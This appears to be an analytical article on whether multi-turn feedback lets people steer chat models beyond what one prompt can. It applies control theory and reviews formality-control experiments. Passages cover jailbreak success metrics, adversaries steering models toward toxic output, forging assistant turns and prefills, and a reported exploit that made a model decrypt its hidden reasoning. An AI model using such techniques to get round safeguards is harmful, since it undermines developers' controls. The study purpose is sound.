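# Closed-loop multi-turn steering of language models compared with single-prompt control

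## How a chat model reads a conversation, and what feedback control is

A language model is a program that continues text, and a chat model is a language model trained to write the replies in a conversation. People steer a chat model mainly through the messages they send. They can put everything into one message and accept the reply, or they can send several messages, reading each reply before writing the next. Steering by reading and correcting is feedback control, which engineers have long used in furnaces, cars and aircraft. With a language model, it is not obvious whether reading the replies gives access to texts that no single message could produce, or only makes the same texts easier or more reliable to get.

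Suppose someone wants a very casual short story from a model that leans towards formal prose. They could write one careful prompt that describes the register and includes a few samples. Or they could ask plainly, read the draft, reply that it is too stiff, and continue this way for five messages. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *GenCtrl*. They asked three small open models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) for stories at a stated level of formality between 0 and 1, and a separate program scored each draft. When a draft missed the target, the model received a template message saying that it had been too formal or too informal and giving the requested and measured scores. A formality level counted as controllable if some request produced a score within 0.1 of it from at least 90% of the opening contexts.

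With a plain first request, none of the three models covered the whole range of formality within five turns. All three erred on the formal side, though their range widened with feedback. With five worked examples in the first message, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. One message with examples worked better than five turns of feedback without them for Qwen and Gemma, but worse for SmolLM3. Models also tended to overcorrect after feedback, so a draft that was too formal was often followed by one that was too informal. Cheng and colleagues had checked that some input could produce each requested level, so these failures of steering don't show that the models were incapable of writing such stories. In a further test on Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), control improved with size,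 so the results are a poor guide to today's largest systems.

### Tokens, sampling and the context window

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, P(next token | all tokens so far). The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), an early attempt to describe prompting in terms of control theory, defines its system as a vocabulary and this probability function, and produces longer sequences by repeating the one-token step.

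The reply also depends on the rule for picking each token. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same reply. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens, and top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens before the draw. The same prompt can therefore fail once and succeed on the next try. If a wanted reply has a 5% chance of appearing, then twenty attempts in fresh conversations give at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Repeating a prompt in this way is called resampling. It uses no information from the failed attempts, so a feedback method has to outperform it before the method's success can be credited to feedback.

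A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and likens it to working memory. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, which would be about 2,500 pages at the ratio given in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, where 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the input can take up 922,000. A conversation of ten or twenty messages would therefore nearly always fit into a single prompt, so length is rarely the difference between a conversation and a single prompt. However, Anthropic notes that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

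### What carries over from one turn to the next

A model's weights (its parameters) stay fixed during a conversation. Unless the application adds outside memory, only the transcript carries over from one turn to the next. The transcript is everything in the model's context so far, including the model's own responses, and the model processes it again for each reply.

OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless" and illustrates this with a knock-knock joke. To get the model's next line, a program sends the opening knock, the reply "Who's there?" and the answer "Orange" together in one request. The model computes its line from those three messages, regardless of when the exchange took place or whether it happened at all. OpenAI can also store the conversation for the developer, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input at every turn.

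Anthropic's interface works the same way by default, and its *Using the Messages API* adds that developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. They can therefore give a model a conversation that never happened. Claude models up to version 4.5 also let developers write the opening words of the model's next reply, but newer models reject such requests. A person using an ordinary chat window cannot write any of the model's words and can get a model response into the transcript only by eliciting it.

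The transcript can also differ from the text on the user's screen. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. On recent Claude models, the interface keeps that reasoning in the context for later turns, while on many older ones it removed the reasoning. The developer receives an empty field in its place unless the request asks for a summary, so the next reply can depend on text that the person steering the model cannot read. In very long conversations, the model may no longer see the earliest messages. Anthropic offers a service that replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, and chat applications may drop the oldest messages entirely.

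### Role markers and the system prompt

The model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, in which role markers show who wrote each part. These special tokens open each message, give its role (usually system, user or assistant) and close it. Developers train their models on text laid out this way. Anthropic describes its models as trained on alternating user and assistant turns, and OpenAI states that gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, will not work correctly without the marker format designed for it. Role markers are one reason a conversation and a single prompt with the same words are different inputs. If someone pastes a whole transcript into one user message, the model's earlier replies are marked as the user's text.

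The system prompt is a message that comes before the user's first one, and the company running the application normally writes it. OpenAI's sample for gpt-oss gives the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff date, the current date and how much reasoning to do. A company might add a tone of voice or a list of subjects to avoid. Anthropic also lets developers insert a system message partway through a conversation, directly after a user turn, with the same authority as the one at the top. The user of a finished product generally sees none of this. Two applications built on the same model can answer the same question differently, and an outsider can discover this only by trying them. A hidden setting is a fact of this kind, which affects the responses but which the person choosing the messages cannot see.

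### Open and closed loops

Control theory is the study of how to get a system to behave in a desired way by choosing its inputs. In home heating, the usual first example, the system is the house and its furnace, the input is the gas valve setting, and the output is the room temperature. The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, which here includes the warmth stored in the walls as well as the air temperature. The controller is whatever chooses the input, and a disturbance is an influence on the system that the controller doesn't choose, such as heat leaking out on a cold night.

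A timer that runs the furnace from six to eight every morning, regardless of how warm the house is, is an open-loop controller. A thermostat, which is a closed-loop controller, measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, and turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, defines a loop as closed if the controller uses a reading of the output to choose its next action, and open if it does not.

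The same chapter puts numbers on the difference, with a car that should hold 65 miles per hour. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each percent of uphill slope takes away 5, so the speed is y = 10u − 5w, where u is the throttle angle and w the slope. An open-loop controller divides the desired speed r by 10, sets the throttle to 6.5 degrees and ignores the speedometer. On a level road the car does exactly 65. On a 1% slope it does 60, an error of 7.69%. A closed-loop controller sets the throttle according to the shortfall, u = 10(r − y). Putting that into the first equation gives

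y = (100r − 5w) / 101.

The slope now slows the car by 5/101 mph, or about 0.05 mph, instead of 5 mph. But on the level road this car goes only 64.4 mph, which is slightly worse than the car without feedback.

A controller with an exact model of its system and no disturbances to correct can calculate the right input in advance, so it gains nothing by measuring the output. Feedback is useful when the controller has not accounted for something, such as a hill ahead or an engine weaker than its specification. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to another control textbook, lists instability and sensor errors among the drawbacks of feedback. For example, a public-address system squeals when the microphone picks up too much of its own loudspeaker, and a thermostat next to a fireplace will leave the rest of the house cold. The swings past the target in the formality experiment are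 a milder problem related to instability.

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that applies these ideas to language models. In a chat, the controller is the person or program that chooses the messages. The model is the system, the transcript is its state, each message is an input and each response is an output. Randomness in sampling acts as a disturbance, and an undisclosed system prompt resembles the engine whose power the driver doesn't know.

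A single prompt, sent in a fresh conversation and judged on the one response, is open-loop control. So is a fixed script, in which the controller chooses several messages beforehand and sends them in order regardless of how the model responds. A conversation is closed-loop only when the controller chooses each message after reading the responses so far, so having several turns does not by itself show that feedback was used. Adaptive prompt search uses feedback between conversations. The controller studies the responses from earlier, separate conversations, improves the prompt, and then sends it alone in a new one. This can look like a single prompt from outside because the final transcript does not show the feedback.

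### The vocabulary of red-teaming

Much of the measured evidence about steering over several turns comes from red-teaming, which means probing a system for behaviour that its developer has tried to prevent. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to comply with a request that it would normally refuse. Researchers use a judge to decide whether an attempt worked. The judge can be a person or a crude search for certain phrases, but it is often a second language model (a judge model) that reads the request and the response and answers yes or no. The attack success rate is the share of test requests that, according to the judge, got the model to give the prohibited content.

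These rates are harder to compare than they look. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider a new jailbreak that scores 65% against 40% for an older one. The judge recorded success more often for the new method, but whether the method is better depends on how each figure was produced. They liken some published comparisons to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. One study may allow a single attempt per request, while another makes many and counts the best. The judge can also be a source of error, since its verdict is only a proxy for what researchers care about. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a precise but worthless rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful.

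Successes are even harder to count fairly in conversations. If a ten-turn chat counts as a success when the judge says yes to any of its ten responses, it has ten chances to succeed, while a single prompt has one. The chat could therefore have a higher success rate even if the controller ignored the replies.

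## A conversation written as a controlled process

A fair comparison between a ten-turn chat and a single prompt must specify what the controller can read before writing each message and which of the model's responses count. Writing the conversation as a step-by-step process in the notation of control theory makes both explicit.

### One turn at a time

We number the turns 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write xₜ for the transcript at the start of turn t. In a new conversation, x₀ is empty or holds only a system prompt. Each turn has three steps.

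1. The controller chooses a message uₜ. Control theorists call its rule for choosing a policy and write it π, so uₜ = π(xₜ).
2. The model produces a response yₜ, drawn at random according to P(yₜ | xₜ, uₜ), the probability of each possible response given that transcript and that message.
3. The software appends both texts to the transcript, so xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + yₜ, where the plus sign means joining texts end to end.

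For given messages, the probability of a two-turn conversation is P(y₀ | x₀, u₀) × P(y₁ | x₁, u₁). The response y₀ appears in both factors because x₁ contains it. A controller can therefore influence the second response through the message u₁ and through what it got the model to write in y₀.

Published versions of this model differ in how they divide the conversation into steps. In *What's the Magic Word?*, each step is one token, written by either the controller or the model. The paper notes that the state of such a system keeps growing, whereas most physical systems are described by a fixed list of quantities. Cheng and colleagues define the state as the latest response alone, but let the next response depend on everything before it. These differences don't affect the argument here as long as the conversation fits in the context window.

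The policy above reads all of xₜ, but a real controller often can't see the system prompt or the model's private reasoning. With a hidden setting s, the response probability becomes P(yₜ | s, xₜ, uₜ), and π reads only the visible part of the transcript. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014), a control theory paper, warns that wrongly assuming a controller has perfect knowledge of the state can inflate the estimated probability of success. Someone would make the same error by testing a chat model with its system prompt in view and then applying the result to outsiders who can't see the prompt.

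### Five ways of using the model

Let G be the set of responses that count as a success, and let p(u) be the probability that the message u, sent in a fresh conversation, gets a response in G.

A single prompt succeeds with probability p(u₀). In a fixed script, the policy depends only on the turn number, but the model's responses still enter the transcript and affect later responses.

With resampling, every attempt starts from x₀, and at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p(u))ⁿ. Adaptive prompt search also starts every conversation from x₀, and its final prompt u*, sent on its own, succeeds with probability p(u*). *Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (2025) describes a similar 2023 method by Luo and colleagues that treats prompting as a control problem. Each round evaluates the response and refines the prompt to fill the gaps. The paper mentions time as a drawback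 because the rounds have to run one after another.

In a closed-loop conversation, uₜ = π(xₜ) and the policy makes use of the responses it reads.

| Arrangement | Conversations | Messages in each | What the controller has observed when it chooses a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Fixed script | 1 | T | Nothing |
| Resampling | n | 1 | Nothing |
| Adaptive prompt search | n, then 1 more | 1 | Responses in earlier conversations |
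| Closed-loop conversation | 1 | Up to T | Responses so far in this conversation |

Adaptive prompt search and closed-loop conversation both use feedback, but only the conversation keeps failed attempts in the model's context. This can help if the model builds on its last draft, or hurt if an early refusal makes later refusals more likely. Practical systems often combine these methods, for instance by running many closed-loop conversations and improving the policy between them.

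The arrangements that use one conversation are also nested. A fixed script is a policy that doesn't depend on the model's replies, and a single prompt is a script with one message. If a closed-loop controller may use any policy and stop at any point, its best policy is trivially at least as good as the best script or the best prompt. Whether it can do strictly better depends partly on the model and partly on the meaning of "reach".

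### What counts as reaching an output

An output is reachable if some allowed choice of messages produces it with at least a stated probability θ.

Whether feedback can make more texts reachable depends partly on θ, the probability a text must exceed to count as reachable. If θ is zero, nearly everything is reachable from a single prompt. Plain sampling gives every token some probability, so any text within the length limit could follow any prompt, and feedback can't add more. Greedy decoding and top-p sampling do rule out some texts, but a nonzero probability is still a very weak requirement, and in practice people care about thresholds like 50% or 90%.

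Another choice is which response has to succeed. Control theorists have names for the two main options, and *SReachTools Kernel Module* (2020), a paper about software for calculating such probabilities, defines both. The terminal-hitting-time problem is to find the probability that the system is in the target set at the final time N, and the first-hitting-time problem is to find the probability that it gets there at any time up to N. In both, the system must also stay within permitted limits along the way. Someone who will publish the last draft of a story cares about the final response. A red-teamer usually counts a success at any turn, because a prohibited answer does harm even if a refusal follows it.

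For a given policy, a recursion in *Approximate Stochastic Reachability for High Dimensional Systems* (2019) gives the first-hitting probability, working backwards from the last turn. Let Vₖ(x) be the probability of success by the end, given transcript x at step k. If x already contains a success, Vₖ(x) is 1. If it doesn't and no turns remain, Vₖ(x) is 0. Otherwise, Vₖ(x) is the average of Vₖ₊₁ over the possible next transcripts, weighted by their probabilities.

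The last open point is whether the target is an exact text or a property that many texts share. A long exact text is very unlikely under sampling. Even if each of 200 tokens had a 90% chance of coming out as wanted, the whole text would have a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, about 7 in 10 billion. The exception is a controller that already has the text and asks the model to copy it. *What's the Magic Word?* excludes a similar trivial case, in which the controller writes the output into the sequence itself, and reports that prompts of up to ten tokens could produce the correct next token at least 97% of the time. With a property such as "formality near 0.3", the probabilities of all qualifying texts add up, so high probability thresholds become realistic.

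### An example with two turns

Suppose someone wants a story at a certain level of formality. A plain request gives a draft that is on target with probability 0.2, too formal with probability 0.5 and too casual with probability 0.3. Asking for "less formal" after a draft that is too formal, or "more formal" after one that is too casual, puts the second draft on target with probability 0.9. The opposite correction never works, and either correction spoils a draft that was already on target. Suppose also that no other single prompt has more than a 0.2 probability of producing a draft that is on target.

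The best fixed script makes the plain request and then asks for something less formal, whatever the first draft was like. Its final draft is on target with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If either draft can count, the probability rises to 0.65, because the first draft is on target with probability 0.2. The closed-loop controller reads the first draft, stops if it is on target, and otherwise asks for the right correction. The backward recursion gives its probability of success as 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.92.

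| Arrangement | Final response on target | Any response on target |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Resampling, two attempts | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Fixed script, two messages | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Closed-loop conversation, up to two messages | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Whether feedback helps depends on the target and how success is defined. If the final response must be on target with probability 0.9, only the closed-loop conversation succeeds, so feedback makes a new output reachable. If any response in the conversation counts and the threshold is 0.6, the fixed script also succeeds, without anyone reading the draft. If any nonzero probability is enough, a single prompt is sufficient. If the target is one exact story out of a thousand equally likely stories at the right level, the probability is 0.00092 with the closed loop and 0.0002 with the single prompt, so both fall below even a 1% threshold.

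The comparison also depends on the number of attempts. Twelve resamples of the plain request give at least one success with probability 0.93, slightly higher than the two-turn conversation's. If someone can make twelve attempts and count only the best, feedback reduces the number of attempts needed but doesn't make new outputs possible.

The two columns agree for the closed-loop controller because it can detect a success and stop. A fixed script can't stop, so it sometimes discards a good draft. If a study counts a fixed script as successful when any of its responses succeeds, a judge still has to read the responses to find the good one, but after the conversation instead of during it.

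All of this assumes that no single prompt beats 0.2. A prompt with well-chosen samples might reach 0.95, and the conversation would then have no advantage.

### Steering a model to any meaning

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) made the earliest attempt to prove something general about such processes. Reports that users had talked a popular chatbot into saying disturbing things prompted them to ask whether users can steer a model to any meaning they choose.

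Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a class of complete sentences that a function treats as equivalent, even if they share no words. In the terms used above, a meaning is a property rather than an exact text. The function has to come from outside the text, in practice from human ratings, so a meaning is less definite the more the raters disagree. On four collections of online answers that people had voted on, the researchers measured an average disagreement of 0.77 to 0.85 bits, where 1 bit is an even split between two options.

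They also consider only "meaningful" sentences, which are those that someone could make by joining, cutting and completing pieces of text from the internet. Such sentences can be false or illogical. The restriction is meant to exclude random strings of tokens, which make up nearly all possible strings.

Soatto and colleagues argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with some small probability. They reserve "controllable" for the stronger condition that a suitable starting text leads to the wanted sentence almost certainly, with θ close to 1.

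The small-probability claim is close to the trivial version of reachability, and the formal definitions don't quite imply even that. A model counts as well-trained if every sentence it produces with probability above some θ is meaningful. This doesn't mean that it produces every meaningful sentence with probability above θ. At most 1/θ sentences can have that much probability, because the probabilities add up to 1.

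The main result is about near-certain control in a stylised conversation. The model's context window holds C tokens. At each step the model adds one token, the user adds one token, and the two oldest tokens drop out. The last ℓ tokens are controllable if, for any starting window and any target sequence of ℓ tokens, some finite sequence of user tokens makes the window end in the target. The user writes half of those ℓ tokens directly, so the difficulty is getting the model to write the other half.

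Soatto and colleagues prove a necessary condition and a sufficient one. The necessary condition is that, whatever the most recent tokens are, every token in the vocabulary can be made the model's next token by some choice of the older ones. The sufficient condition is much stronger: with every other token in the window held fixed, changing the token in one particular position must produce each possible next token exactly once. Ordinary language models seem unlikely to meet it, because replacing a word a few sentences back with a near-synonym will often leave the most probable next token unchanged, so that two different inputs give the same output.

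To get around this, Soatto and colleagues work with meanings instead of sentences. They postulate that a well-trained model, although many-to-one on sentences, is in effect one-to-one on meanings, so that each meaning is reached from a single meaning. They call this postulate the "most fragile element" of their analysis and consider a proper test too large to run. Even if it holds, the proof still has a gap, because it needs a one-to-one relation in a single position, which a one-to-one relation between whole contexts does not guarantee.

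The theorems also leave out sampling noise, so the near-certainty in the result comes from treating the model as deterministic. If a deterministic model has no hidden settings, a controller that knows the model can calculate every response in advance, and a fixed script can achieve whatever a closed-loop conversation can. The result therefore concerns whether a suitable sequence of messages exists, and gives no evidence that reading the responses extends what a user can reach.

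The experiments test whether language models can rate answers the way people do, and none of them steers a model through a conversation. LLaMA-7B, for example, agreed with human choices of the more helpful answer 61.1% of the time, compared with 50.3% for always giving the same verdict. *What's the Magic Word?* also objects that the theory is hard to apply because it excludes meaningless sentences, while real users can type anything.

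A later part of *Taming AI Bots* reintroduces the randomness in the model's responses. It describes an adversary who wants to minimise the expected number of turns before the model says something toxic. This is a first-hitting problem, and reading each response could plausibly help the adversary succeed in fewer turns. The paper formulates the problem but doesn't calculate how many turns any policy would take.

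### Measuring which outputs a dialogue reaches

In *GenCtrl*, the source of the formality experiment described earlier, Cheng and colleagues estimated control from sampled conversations, so they needed no such assumptions about the inside of the model. The output is a measurement of the response, such as its formality score or its number of characters. A value is reachable at turn t from a given opening if some sequence of messages u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ leads to a response with that value. It is controllable if it is reachable from every opening. Both properties describe the text of the response at a stated turn. The definition is open-loop in form, since it only requires that such a sequence exists.

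The estimate works by running many dialogues with randomly chosen requests and recording where they end up. For formality, the scale from 0 to 1 divides into N = 10 bands, each 0.1 wide. The method ignores any band that a random dialogue hits with probability below p = 0.05. If a band has probability p or more, then m independent dialogues all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bands, the probability of missing at least one of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping this below a chosen error rate δ requires

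m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and m must also be at least N. For δ = 0.05 this comes to 104 dialogues. The bound needs no knowledge of how the model works. Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma3-4B by repeating the whole estimate 200 times, and found that about 40 dialogues would have been enough in that case.

To get from reachable to controllable, they repeated the procedure from k different openings and kept only the bands that appeared every time. The number of openings depends on α, the share of openings that may fail (0.1 here), a tolerance ε for wrongly included bands (0.05) and an error rate δ_C:

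k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α).

Reaching 95% overall confidence required 204 dialogues for each of 61 openings, or 12,444 in total. Each opening needed more than 104 dialogues because the chances of error add up across the openings.

A verdict of "not controllable" does not rule out that some message could reliably produce the desired output. The dialogues use random requests, so a band is excluded if those requests rarely hit it, even if one unusual message would hit it every time. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only for the chosen distribution of inputs, set of openings and measurement. This explains how a model can be judged not controllable at a formality level that they had produced by hand.

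Keeping only the bands that appear from all 61 openings is also stricter than the definition, which allows 10% of openings to fail. A band that 92% of openings reach should count as controllable, but it has less than a 1% chance of appearing from all 61. The paper asserts that its estimate never leaves out a controllable band, but this is true only for bands that every opening reaches. The true coverage could therefore be higher than reported.

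With five worked examples in the first message, and judged at the fifth turn, the models covered these shares of the requested range:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Qwen's perfect score on formality did not predict its performance on word length, where it tended to fall back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. When the task was to write a string of 1 to 10 characters, Gemma did best, covering 80% of the lengths. Even when the request was for an odd or an even number, only Qwen was fully controllable. SmolLM3 usually got the number right, but control requires success from nearly every opening, which it did not achieve.

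Full coverage doesn't imply accuracy either. It means that every band contains the output of at least one request, but that request may have named a different level. Qwen3-4B was fairly accurate on formality, with a median error of 0.09. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was given no worked examples, missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

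In these dialogues, the program puts the previous draft's score into each correction, so the messages depend on earlier outputs and the loop is closed in the same sense as a thermostat's. In one dialogue with Qwen3-4B, the request was for 25.65% formality. The first draft, "wow i'm so tired of this weather", scored 12.27%, and the next draft, after one correction, scored 25.24%.

The program follows a single rule throughout. Its only free choice is the requested value, which it draws at random before the dialogue starts. The experiment therefore estimates what one policy achieves over many requests, which may be far less than the best choice of messages could achieve. In one dialogue with a target of 96.31%, the drafts scored 99.72%, 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%, and the fifth was identical to the second. These drafts were within the 0.1 margin, but the corrections had stopped helping. A person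 would probably have tried a different kind of message by then.

The main runs used greedy decoding, so the opening and the requested value determined everything that followed. Replaying the program's recorded messages as a fixed script would have produced the same results. Cheng and colleagues also ran the models with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and saw the same broad pattern, with more scattered outputs. They did not run dialogues in which the follow-up messages asked for another draft without giving the score. The growth in coverage between the first and fifth turns may therefore come partly from the information in the feedback and partly from having four more tries.

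## Whether one prompt can stand in for a whole conversation

The main argument that feedback cannot elicit replies beyond the reach of a single prompt is that a model's reply depends only on the text in its context, not on how that text was produced. If some transcript makes the wanted reply very likely, a controller could submit the whole transcript as one prompt.

### The proof

Take a policy π that holds a conversation of exactly T turns, and count only the last reply. Let z be the final context, meaning everything in front of the model when it starts that reply, and let g(z) be the probability that the reply falls in the success set G. The earlier replies are random, so the policy arrives at different final contexts on different runs, each with some probability Pr(z | π). Its overall probability of success is

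Pr(success | π) = Σ Pr(z | π) g(z) ≤ g(z*),

where the sum runs over all the final contexts the policy can arrive at, and z* is the one with the highest g. The inequality holds because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. A controller that submits z* directly succeeds with probability g(z*), so it does at least as well as the policy, however cleverly the policy reacts to what it reads.

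In the two-turn story example, the final context can consist of the plain request, a draft that is too formal, and a request for something less formal. The model's next draft is then on target with probability 0.9, compared with 0.2 for the best single message. A developer could get the same 0.9 without first reading any of the model's output by writing the overly formal draft themselves, labeling it as the model's, and sending all three messages in one request.

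The length limit is no obstacle, because z* was the model's context in some run of the conversation, so it fits in the context window. If the application had replaced early messages with a summary, z* contains the summary. The number of messages hardly matters either, because a single request can hold up to 100,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Create a Message*.

The proof's other premises are less secure. It assumes that only the last reply counts, that the controller can write both its own turns and the model's, that the controller knows z*, and that any hidden setting is fixed. If that setting varies between applications, the best transcript may vary too, and the controller can then benefit from finding out which application it faces.

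### Successes before the last turn

The closed-loop controller in the story example succeeded with probability 0.92, compared with 0.9 for the best final context. The proof is still correct, but the controller violates one of the proof's premises. It stops if the first draft is on target, so it reads that draft before deciding whether to make it the final reply. The final reply is therefore selected, much like the best of several resamples.

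A weaker bound covers this case. Let M be the highest g of any context that the conversation could pass through. Each reply fails with probability at least 1 − M, whatever came before it, so n replies all fail with probability at least (1 − M)ⁿ. This gives

Pr(at least one success in n turns) ≤ 1 − (1 − M)ⁿ.

The right-hand side equals the probability of at least one success from sending the best context n times in fresh conversations. In the story example, M is 0.9 and n is 2, so the bound is 0.99, above the 0.92. With more turns, the difference between one attempt and several can be very large. If no context gives a success probability above 20%, a ten-turn conversation in which any reply counts could still succeed up to 89% of the time. Matching that rate with the supplied transcript takes as many attempts as the conversation has replies.

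### Who can write the model's turns

A base model is a language model that has not yet been trained to act as a chat assistant. It continues whatever text it receives and does not separate its own words from the user's, so a user can give it any context. Someone running an open-weight chat model on their own computer can do the same, because they control the role markers and can even write the model's private reasoning. A controller that knows z* can therefore always submit it to either kind of model.

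A user of an ordinary chat window can't reproduce a conversation's role markers by pasting the transcript into one message, and the proof doesn't relate the pasted version's success probability to that of z*. For many tasks the difference is probably small. If someone pastes a stiff draft and asks for a looser version, the revision should depend much more on the draft than on who wrote it. Authorship seems more likely to matter when the next reply depends on something the model has said, such as whether it has already agreed to a plan. Even then, a pasted transcript may work fairly well. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal states and found that models identify who is speaking more by style than by role markers.

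Developers have more freedom than chat users because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic let them supply the model's earlier turns. According to OpenAI's *Compact a response*, such messages are presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions. Google attaches an encrypted signature to Gemini's output, but according to Google's *Thought signatures*, the interface accepts ordinary text turns without one. The rules are stricter for function calls, which are the model's instructions to outside software, such as to look up a flight. With Gemini 3 models, a request fails if a function call in the current turn lacks its signature. Google strongly discourages developers from inserting calls that Gemini didn't make, but it documents a way to skip the check for cases such as moving a conversation from another model.

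Developers can't write the opening of a newer Claude model's next reply, with one exception. When a model refuses partway through a reply, Anthropic may issue a token for retrying the request on another model. The developer can then include the unfinished reply for the second model to continue, but can only return words that a Claude model wrote.

Private reasoning is the hardest part of a transcript to supply. All three companies return it in encrypted form, so a developer can send it back with a later request but can't read or compose it. On Anthropic's newest models, according to the company's *Preserved thinking*, a block of reasoning remains usable only if the system prompt, the tool definitions and all the earlier messages are the same as when Claude wrote it. Otherwise, the interface either returns an error or drops the reasoning and lets Claude answer without it.

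Anthropic says in a help article of the same title that it made the change because a user could get Claude to decrypt and print a block of reasoning by editing the conversation before it. Others could then use that reasoning to train a model without permission. The check applies to all developers using Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026.

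These restrictions affect the argument only if earlier reasoning is still in the context at the last turn. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for the GPT-5.5 generation, describes conversations in which the reasoning from each step is removed before the next. An invented history can then match a real context token for token. But OpenAI now lets some models use the reasoning from all earlier turns, and recent Claude models keep it too. The real final context then contains passages that no developer can write, and an invented history without them is a different context, which may do better or worse. A developer can still resend a real conversation unchanged to get as many new last replies as they like, but only after holding that conversation.

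### Whether models treat invented turns as their own

Someone who hasn't held the conversation has to invent the model's turns, and may write things that the model would never have written.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how models react to earlier replies they did not write. They asked each model to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions on which it made the same choice across seven paraphrases. They then inserted an earlier answer in which the model appeared to pick the other option, and asked for a final answer. In 28% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted choice but, when asked, accepted the inserted answer as its own. In another 4%, it said the answer was not its own but kept the inserted choice. Wang and colleagues also inserted invented reasoning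 and invented openings of replies. Depending on the kind of insertion, Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the passages that went against its preference, with no false positives.

A model may abandon an inserted answer because it detects that someone else wrote it, or because it strongly prefers a different answer. The results point mostly to preference. Across the eight models in this experiment, the odds of departing from the inserted answer were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when it opposed the model's usual choice than when it agreed. A model that had given the unusual answer itself might have reversed just as often. The experiment couldn't test this because the researchers had selected questions on which the model almost never gives that answer.

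In a further test, the researchers replaced one assistant turn in existing conversations and asked 14 models whether they could tell. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of replaced turns from original ones. The original turns came from public collections of conversations, so a good score shows that a model can spot a turn that doesn't fit, not that it recognizes its own writing. Models almost never objected to the replaced turn when simply asked to continue the conversation. Other results also suggest that models rely on superficial cues. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages in one set of transcripts, and removing them changed how often models attributed the messages to themselves. On programming transcripts, Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

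An invented turn can change a model's probabilities even when its reply doesn't dispute the turn. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. They measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, and lower when text carried the assistant's role markers than when the same text appeared as a user's message. The base version's entropy was almost the same on its own text as on other models' text, and the markers affected it only modestly. Chat training therefore seems to create much of the difference in entropy between a real transcript and an imitation. This difference was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest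 at about 70 billion.

The content of a supplied opening also affects the rest of the reply. G. and Lindsey asked a chat model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, then supplied an opening about haggis. The model was less certain about the rest of its reply than when the prompt had asked about haggis. The same happened in all eight subject areas they tried, while the base model showed the reverse. They conclude that a model's behaviour after a supplied opening differs from its natural behaviour. Their experiments used simple prompts and models well behind the current frontier.

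Higher entropy takes probability away from the model's most likely reply, but may add some to replies it would otherwise almost never give. An invented transcript could therefore be worse than the real one it imitates, or better than anything an actual conversation would produce. The transcript argument holds in both cases, because its proof compares the policy only with the best transcript the policy itself could produce. But if the controller can't work out the model's turns exactly, a close imitation isn't guaranteed to do as well.

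### Existence and search

A controller that can write every token still has to find the right ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible drafts of 200 tokens, and z* may depend on the details of one of them. In a conversation, the model writes its own half of the transcript, so the controller only has to choose its own messages, and it can observe at each turn whether the last one helped.

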